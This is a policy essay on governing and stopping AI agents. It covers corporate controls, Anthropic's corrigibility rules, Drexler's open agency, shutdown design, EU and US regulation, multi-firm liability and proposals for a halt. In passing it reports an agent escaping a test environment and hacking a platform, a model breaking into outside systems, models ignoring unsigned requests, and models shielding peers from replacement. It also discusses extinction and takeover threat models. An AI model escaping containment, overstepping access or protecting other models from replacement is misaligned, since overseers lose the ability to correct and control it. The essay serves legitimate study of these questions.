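Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, suggested in October that companies treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised. According to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026), he also wants an authorised person always to be able to stop a model mid-task. Banks limit what a senior trader can do instead of relying on good character alone. The comparison is useful because companies can apply it without knowing whether a model is zealous, confused or scheming. It is less reassuring about speed, since a model can do a trader's day of work in minutes.

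Anthropic relies more on character. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, it asks the model to avoid undermining human oversight, and to put this ahead of its other values, including its broader ethics, during the current period of AI development. Claude may disagree openly and refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape in order to avoid correction or shutdown. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without knowing it.

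This allows refusals like the one that protected the bank's customers in the lending experiment, but not resistance to being stopped. A model can safely have much more freedom to refuse to start a job than to refuse to stop one. But writing a rule down doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Claude Fable 5 almost never ignored a request it could verify, yet it ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned requests in the command-line tasks.

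### Plans that include their own revision

Drexler thinks open agency largely avoids the problem. In a footnote to *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he argues that sensible plans always include plans for revising them, so corrigibility is "inherent, not a challenge". He has a point about the planners, which will draft a different plan if the managers change the brief. But how well a plan's provision for revision works depends on its details, and the liver damage in the drug trial would test those details.

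If only the managers can revise the plan, a doctor who sees the first bad blood test has to persuade them before the dosing stops. The company would do better to separate the power to stop the trial from the power to change the plan. Many people, including doctors at every clinic, could be allowed to halt the trial, and only a few to restart it or choose a new plan.

The speed of a stop order also matters. Suppose the clinics send in results once a week and the managers take two days to decide. On average, the order to stop then goes out five and a half days after the first bad result, by which time 200 patients on a daily dose will have taken 1,100 doses. A rule agreed in advance could suspend dosing as soon as a test result crosses a set limit, without waiting for anyone to revise anything. For agents that place orders in seconds, the budget for each task may be the only limit that takes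 effect fast enough.

An AI system may be in the middle of a task when it is told to shut down. Soares and colleagues ask what shutting down should mean for an agent that has begun to construct a building. If the agent lets go of the heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to take down what it has built, parts of the agent must keep running for hours or days. Dividing the work among several agents doesn't remove this difficulty. Someone must still bring a pressurized reactor to a safe state, and patients still need liver tests after their last dose. Each task therefore needs a safe stopping point, chosen before the task begins, and someone responsible for reaching it.

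One large advantage of limited tasks is that an agent's permission and budget run out when its task ends, so the project stops unless somebody approves the next step. With a unitary agent, the project continues unless somebody intervenes. Limited tasks are therefore safer when managers are absent, divided or confused, regardless of the models' goals.

Firms and states cast doubt on Drexler's more general claim. They too consist of people with limited roles, yet some firms and states defend their goals fiercely, and they can do so even if no member is especially stubborn. A department whose budget depends on a project will tend to report that the project is going well, and leaders often appoint successors who share their aims. AI critics that keep no memory between plans have no careers to protect, but an agency can still develop similar habits. Its human managers have careers, its developers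 might reward monitors when projects finish on time, and a monitor might shield another model from replacement, as some models did in the peer-preservation tests.

It can be good for goals to be hard to change. A constitution that one leader could easily rewrite would offer little protection, and a trial plan that one manager could easily revise might soon lose its blood tests. The company should make it easy to make a plan more cautious and hard to make it less cautious. It has to do this through rules and authority, even if the planning models will readily write another draft.

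### Stopping a network that nobody owns

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that, at the extreme, the robot in their game could represent all AI systems together and the person could represent humanity. But humanity doesn't make decisions as one person, and no switch connects to every system. In a network with many owners, each owner can usually stop only their own agents.

Whether stopping one agent is enough depends on how the harm arises. Either of the two booksellers on Amazon could have ended the price spiral by withdrawing its bot, because each bot was responding to the other. But an owner who withdraws an agent from an overfished lake just leaves more fish for the rest. If ten firms must all stop their agents to end some harm, and each does so independently with a probability of 0.9, all ten will stop only about 35 per cent of the time. Their decisions may not be independent, though,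 because a firm that stops before its rivals loses business to them, which gives each firm a reason to wait.

People can also act on whatever connects the agents. A bank can freeze an account, a hospital can withdraw access to its records, and a market operator can suspend trading if it has the safeguards to do so. These measures may work even when nobody understands the network as a whole. They are also blunt, since freezing a payment system to stop one group of agents would also delay wages and medical supplies.

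Correcting such a network will therefore often mean changing its rules or payments while it keeps running. Renegotiating the contracts that pay the builder, supplier and bank for each milestone could take months, which is too slow to help a patient whose liver is failing now.

People's ability to stop AI agents also depends on what they can still do without the agents. A hospital that has let agents order its drugs for ten years may have the legal authority and technical means to switch them off but not dare to, because none of its staff remember how to place an order.

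## Laws and institutions under each model

Lawmakers have to decide who must obey a law, and their choice depends partly on where they think the danger is. If they think it is in one powerful model, they regulate the company that trains it. If they think the same model can be safe in one scaffold and dangerous in another, they regulate whoever assembles and runs the agents. If they worry about what agents do to each other, they regulate the markets and networks where agents meet. Governments have concentrated on developers so far, perhaps because they are few and easy to find.

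### Rules for developers

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. A common estimate of the computation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens just passes the threshold. The limit suits the unitary model better than a patchwork. Fifty specialised models that each took 10²⁴ operations would all fall below it, even if together they could do far more than one model above it. The European Commission can also designate smaller models, but only one at a time.

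Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has had the power to investigate these developers and fine them up to 3 per cent of their yearly sales. It first looked into two incidents from that summer, in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. It asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The Commission was still assessing the replies in early December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations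 to open that month or in January.

The companies may have a strong defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service. Apollo Research reads this exemption as ending once a model is deployed, even if only inside the company. On that reading, a model that already writes code for the developer's staff could fall under the Act, though this is less certain for general-purpose models than for complete AI systems. A model that has only been tested would still be exempt.

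The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of a system outside the laboratory or a simulation. The Commission may not be able to rely on this exception, even for an agent that broke into a real company, because the developers meant the tests to stay inside a laboratory or simulation. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could instead count as failures to assess risk during internal research.

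Exempting research makes sense if AI is like a toaster, which can't hurt customers until the manufacturer sells it. It makes much less sense under the unitary model, because a system might do its worst damage while its developers are still finding out what it can do.

The United States has tried to intervene just before models are released. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners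 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress cites a report that the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

An arrangement like this can act quickly, but a developer that doesn't know the standard can't easily challenge a decision. In August, five Democratic senators asked which officials make these decisions and under what legal powers (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). Officials with this much discretion could also favour a company for political reasons.

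Members of Congress have proposed three bills that would give the process a legal basis. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Rule on release | Status in early December 2026 |
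|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval first | Introduced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Revised proposal |

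The SAFE AI Act fits the unitary model most closely, because evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before it released them. Regulators could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research, which could effectively ban fully automated research. One of the sponsors describes the bill as a floor for state laws, not a ceiling (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

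The SAFE AI Act would make emergency orders to halt a model available almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start after 18 months. METR estimates that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. If that trend continued, it would double five times in those 18 months, and evaluators would begin work on models that could handle tasks 32 times as long as today's.

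The SI Force, a White House body, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. In a letter to the Senate, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition argues that voluntary transparency isn't enough and asks for binding standards and compulsory independent audits.

Even a good test of a model before release leaves out how customers will use it. Evaluators who tested Claude Opus 4.1 as a single agent would have found it much more ethical than the organizations Shen and colleagues built from it.

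### Rules for whoever assembles and runs the agents

The drug company can't change what its models learned in training, but it decides what tools they get, how much they can spend and who reads their reports. Some rules therefore apply to companies in its position.

The EU's AI Act sets duties for deployers, the people and organizations that use AI systems in their work. A deployer that uses AI in a field the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, must monitor how the system works, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign trained people with the authority to oversee it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for the listed fields from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

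The European Commission explains that agents are not a separate category under the Act, because its definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models already cover them. At the drug company, an agent that ranks applicants for jobs at the plant would come under the high-risk rules, but one that spends millions on reactor vessels would not, because the list of high-risk uses covers hiring but not purchasing.

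The Singapore government's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises companies to limit an agent's tools and data before it starts work, decide which of its actions need human approval, and make particular people responsible for it. Banks have long used a related precaution, separation of duties, under which the employee who orders a payment can't also approve it. The drug company could similarly let its purchasing agent choose a supplier but not pay one. If a second agent approves the payments, it should preferably not be prone to make the same mistakes as the first.

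Naming a responsible person helps only if that person can do the job. A manager who receives 600 approval requests in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each. If an approved request proves disastrous, the log will record that a human approved it, which protects the company's executives more than anyone else. A sensible rule would therefore require a company to show how long its approvers spend on each request and how often they refuse.

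Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, argue that oversight should shift towards the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents. This software can fail to pass a constraint in the drug company's brief to the agents that need it. An inspector could look for this failure by comparing the original brief with the instructions each agent received, but tests of the underlying models would not reveal it.

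Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) starts from older law and economics about people who act on behalf of others. An employer often knows less than the employee, must leave some decisions to them, and worries about their loyalty. Employers usually respond by paying for good results, monitoring the work and punishing misconduct. Kolt doubts that these methods will work well for AI agents, whose decisions can be hard to interpret and which act at great speed and scale. An AI agent may also delegate work to other agents unknown to the company using it, so the company should decide in advance whether to allow this and on what terms.

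Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, or that nobody could have foreseen it. The rule seems right for a company that chose to give an agent a budget, but it leaves courts to decide how to divide responsibility between the developer and the deployer, each of whom has evidence that the other lacks.

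### Rules for the places where agents meet

A company can keep detailed records of its own agents and still not know who sent the agent on the other side of a deal. Reid and colleagues examine who is in a position to act on each risk, and argue that controls become harder for a company to apply as its agents begin to deal with those of other firms and then with strangers. Some risks fall to no existing organisation. The paper maps these gaps for policymakers but does not recommend particular laws.

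Alan Chan and colleagues propose ways to fill some of them in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025). They define infrastructure as shared systems outside the agents, comparable to the HTTPS protocol that secures connections to websites. These systems would link an agent's actions to the agent and to a person or company. They would also shape how agents deal with each other, for example with separate channels for agents or ways to make binding commitments. Finally, they would detect harmful actions and remedy them, which could include undoing a transaction.

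If an unknown agent offers the drug company 20 reactor vessels at half price, a verified identity would let the company check which business is responsible for the offer. A certificate could show that the agent has permission to sign a contract of that size. A delay before payment becomes final would leave time to reverse a fraud, but none of these measures would show that the vessels are any good.

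Identifying agents' owners can also threaten their privacy. A government could use a register of owners to find out who sent an agent to read about abortion or join a protest. A better design would let most agents prove that they have a responsible owner without revealing who it is, and would require a court order to disclose the name. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology began work on standards for agents, including their identity and authorisation, in February 2026.

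Competition law already addresses harm that arises between firms, but it usually requires proof of an agreement between them. California's AB 325, also in force since January 2026, bans the use of a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also forbids coercing a business into adopting the prices such an algorithm recommends. Neither rule would cover software like that of the German petrol stations if it raised prices without agreement or coercion. Regulators could respond without having to prove intent, by limiting how often sellers change prices or how quickly they can see each other's.

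### Four firms and a power cut

The three approaches assign responsibility differently in a case that involves no agreement, malice or broken rule. Suppose the drug company's half-built plant shares an industrial estate with its steel supplier, a haulage firm and a cold store full of medicines. The estate's power connection can carry 9 megawatts, of which the cold store and other small users need 2. The connection is nearly idle at night, so the estate's pricing agent cuts the price at 2 a.m.

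The drug company's agent responds by moving boiler tests to that hour, the steel supplier's agent moves a furnace run, and the haulage firm's agent moves lorry charging. Each job needs 4 megawatts and is within the firm's contract and the agent's authority. Together with the small users, they need 14 megawatts, so a safety switch cuts the power, and £3 million of medicines spoil before anyone reaches the cold store.

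Under the standard legal test of causation, a defendant's conduct caused a loss only if the loss would not have happened without it. If the drug company had stayed off the network, the total would still have been 10 megawatts and the power would still have failed. The same is true of the other two firms, so under this test none of the three caused the loss.

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a test for such cases, under which conduct counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Any two of the jobs were enough to overload the connection, but no single job was, so each firm's conduct counts as a cause. That still doesn't make the firm negligent, since its agent couldn't see what the others had planned.

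| Approach | Who would answer for the loss | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for developers | Whoever trained the agents' models | Test results, and reruns showing that a reasonable model would have noticed the danger |
| Rules for deployers | Each firm, for its own agent | Instructions, permissions, logs and the name of whoever approved them |
| Rules for interaction | The estate, which ran the shared network | A common, time-stamped record of all the agents' plans, linked to their owners |

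The developers have a good defence if the models did what their users asked. Perhaps all three agents picked the same hour because they ran on one base model, but any competent buyer might have picked the cheapest hour. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, but a court would have to decide whether that covers an intended purchase with an unintended effect. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

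The owner of the medicines would get little help from the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, but it compensates only individuals and excludes damage to property used only for business. A patient injured by a spoiled medicine could have a claim, but the firm that lost its whole stock would have to rely on other law.

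If the court holds the three firms equally responsible, each firm's share of the loss is £1 million. If the haulage firm is bankrupt and each firm is liable only for its own share, the owner recovers £2 million. If each is instead liable for the whole loss, the drug company and the steel supplier pay £1.5 million each, and the owner recovers the full £3 million. The second rule protects victims better, but it gives companies a reason to avoid dealing with small firms that might not be able to pay.

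The estate looks like the best defendant. The loss wouldn't have happened without its price cut, only the estate could see the total demand, and it could have prevented the overload cheaply by making firms reserve power. With 7 megawatts available for large jobs, a reservation system would have accepted the first 4-megawatt job and moved the others to different hours. The owner would have difficulty proving this because most of the evidence is in the estate's records. A rule for shared networks should therefore require the operator to keep such records and hand them over after a serious loss.

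No such answer would be available if the agents had affected each other through something with no operator, such as the open internet. An insurance pool funded by everyone who runs agents could then compensate victims without anyone having to decide who was at fault. But it would give a careless firm little reason to take more care unless its contributions rose with the risks it took.

### The case for a halt

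Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent system built with anything like present methods to kill everyone, whoever builds it. They don't rely on liability because no one would be left to sue. One company's restraint wouldn't prevent the disaster if a less careful company carried on, and they don't expect tests before release to prevent it either. They conclude in their book that governments must stop the development of such systems everywhere.

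They propose an international ban, enforced by controlling the specialised chips that training requires. As a cautious limit, they suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Countries would also have to restrict research into more efficient methods and enforce the ban against states that reject it, by military force if necessary.

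A limit on chips alone would weaken over time. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every eight months, after four years the permitted chips could do what had once required 64 times as many. The proposal therefore needs its ban on research too, but a regulator can count chips much more easily than it can detect research on someone's laptop.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A national ban would not stop developers in other countries, so it could satisfy Yudkowsky and Soares only as a step towards a treaty.

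Someone who put the risk of disaster at 10 per cent, far from near certainty, might still support a halt because they thought that risk far too high for a few companies to impose on everybody. But the lower the estimate, the more the drawbacks of a halt matter, including delaying treatments for disease by years. A halt would also do nothing about agents built from existing models, which can already fix prices or gradually replace workers.

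Concentration of power is a harder problem. An authority that decides who may own advanced chips would have enormous influence over the economy, and a government that gained control of it could exempt its own military. Banning the release of models while still allowing their internal use would be worse, since a few companies would keep abilities that nobody else had. Supporters can reply that an uncontrolled race may also end with one company or state far ahead, and that a treaty with many inspectors is at least designed to prevent this. This reply works only if governments agree to inspections they can't evade.

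### Drexler's alternative

Drexler rejects the premise that advanced AI will be catastrophic unless researchers first make breakthroughs in alignment. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* he argues that people can use very capable systems without trusting each one, so "arguments for restrictions on AI development" shouldn't assume those breakthroughs are necessary. His argument doesn't rule out restrictions with other justifications. He also thinks solving alignment wouldn't be enough, because people could still build something dangerous through malice or incompetence.

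He compares the argument for restrictions with the campaign against nuclear weapons. Critics have argued that some leading campaigners exaggerated the dangers of radiation and reactors. The campaigners failed to stop the arms race, but helped to slow the development of safer reactors that could have reduced climate change. The comparison shows that a false alarm can do lasting harm, but not that the alarm about AI is false. It is also limited because an AI system that goes wrong might design another one, which a reactor can't do.

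Drexler's strategy rests on two ideas, which he summarises in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. The first is defensive stability, in which countries are so well protected that attacking them is pointless. AI could help to reach it by designing and producing defensive systems very quickly and on a very large scale. The second is structured transparency, which means revealing particular facts to particular people while protecting other secrets, so that rivals can check each other's intentions.

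Suppose two countries each suspect that the other is using a data centre to plan an attack. They could let inspectors ask only a short list of agreed questions, such as whether any computing job is being used to design weapons. Software would search the centre's records, remove trade secrets from the answer and limit the number of questions per week. Neither country would see the other's models. Each would have to trust that the other's records are complete, which probably means checking them against the centre's measured power use.

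He also argues that AI will weaken the motive for conflict by making everyone vastly richer. His argument assumes that the value of resources rises with their logarithm, so that each doubling is worth the same amount. Take two countries with equal resources. They can share future growth equally, or one can gamble on winning 90 per cent of the total, and the loser stays as rich as it is now. The gamble is worthwhile if

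p × ln(1.8 × growth) > ln(growth)

where p is the chance of winning and growth is how many times larger total resources become. If resources double, a country should gamble when p is above 54 per cent. If they grow a thousandfold, p has to be above 92 per cent, and Drexler thinks no country could justify that much confidence about an AI race.

The calculation works for leaders who care about how much their country has. Those who want to have more than their rival, or fear that a rival with 90 per cent would use it against them, would still be tempted at much lower odds. Drexler accepts that abundance doesn't provide security, so he adds defence and inspection.

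Drexler's strategy needs time that the world may not have. Countries would have to build defences before somebody used the same AI capabilities to attack, and attacking is often easier. A group releasing a new virus needs to succeed only once, while vaccines and air filters have to reach billions of people. Drexler hopes that analysts will prepare plans early so that governments can change course once the danger is obvious. That might work for an arms race that builds up over years, but it would fail if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the decisive change comes suddenly and leaves no second attempt.

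Open agency could concentrate power too, even if it works as Drexler intends. A general who plans a coup needs officers and soldiers, many of whom may refuse. With an agency of obedient AI systems, a small group of leaders would have plans, workers and perhaps weapons without needing so many people to cooperate. Other people therefore need outside institutions to protect them from the leaders, such as courts and legislatures that can inspect the agency's plans and cut off its budget.

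The inspection system also needs safeguards against misuse by its owners, because software that searches private records for weapons could search them for political opponents. Drexler suggests, among other safeguards, requiring several parties to approve each search. If four of five countries must approve, no country can spy alone, but any two that have something to hide can block an inspection.
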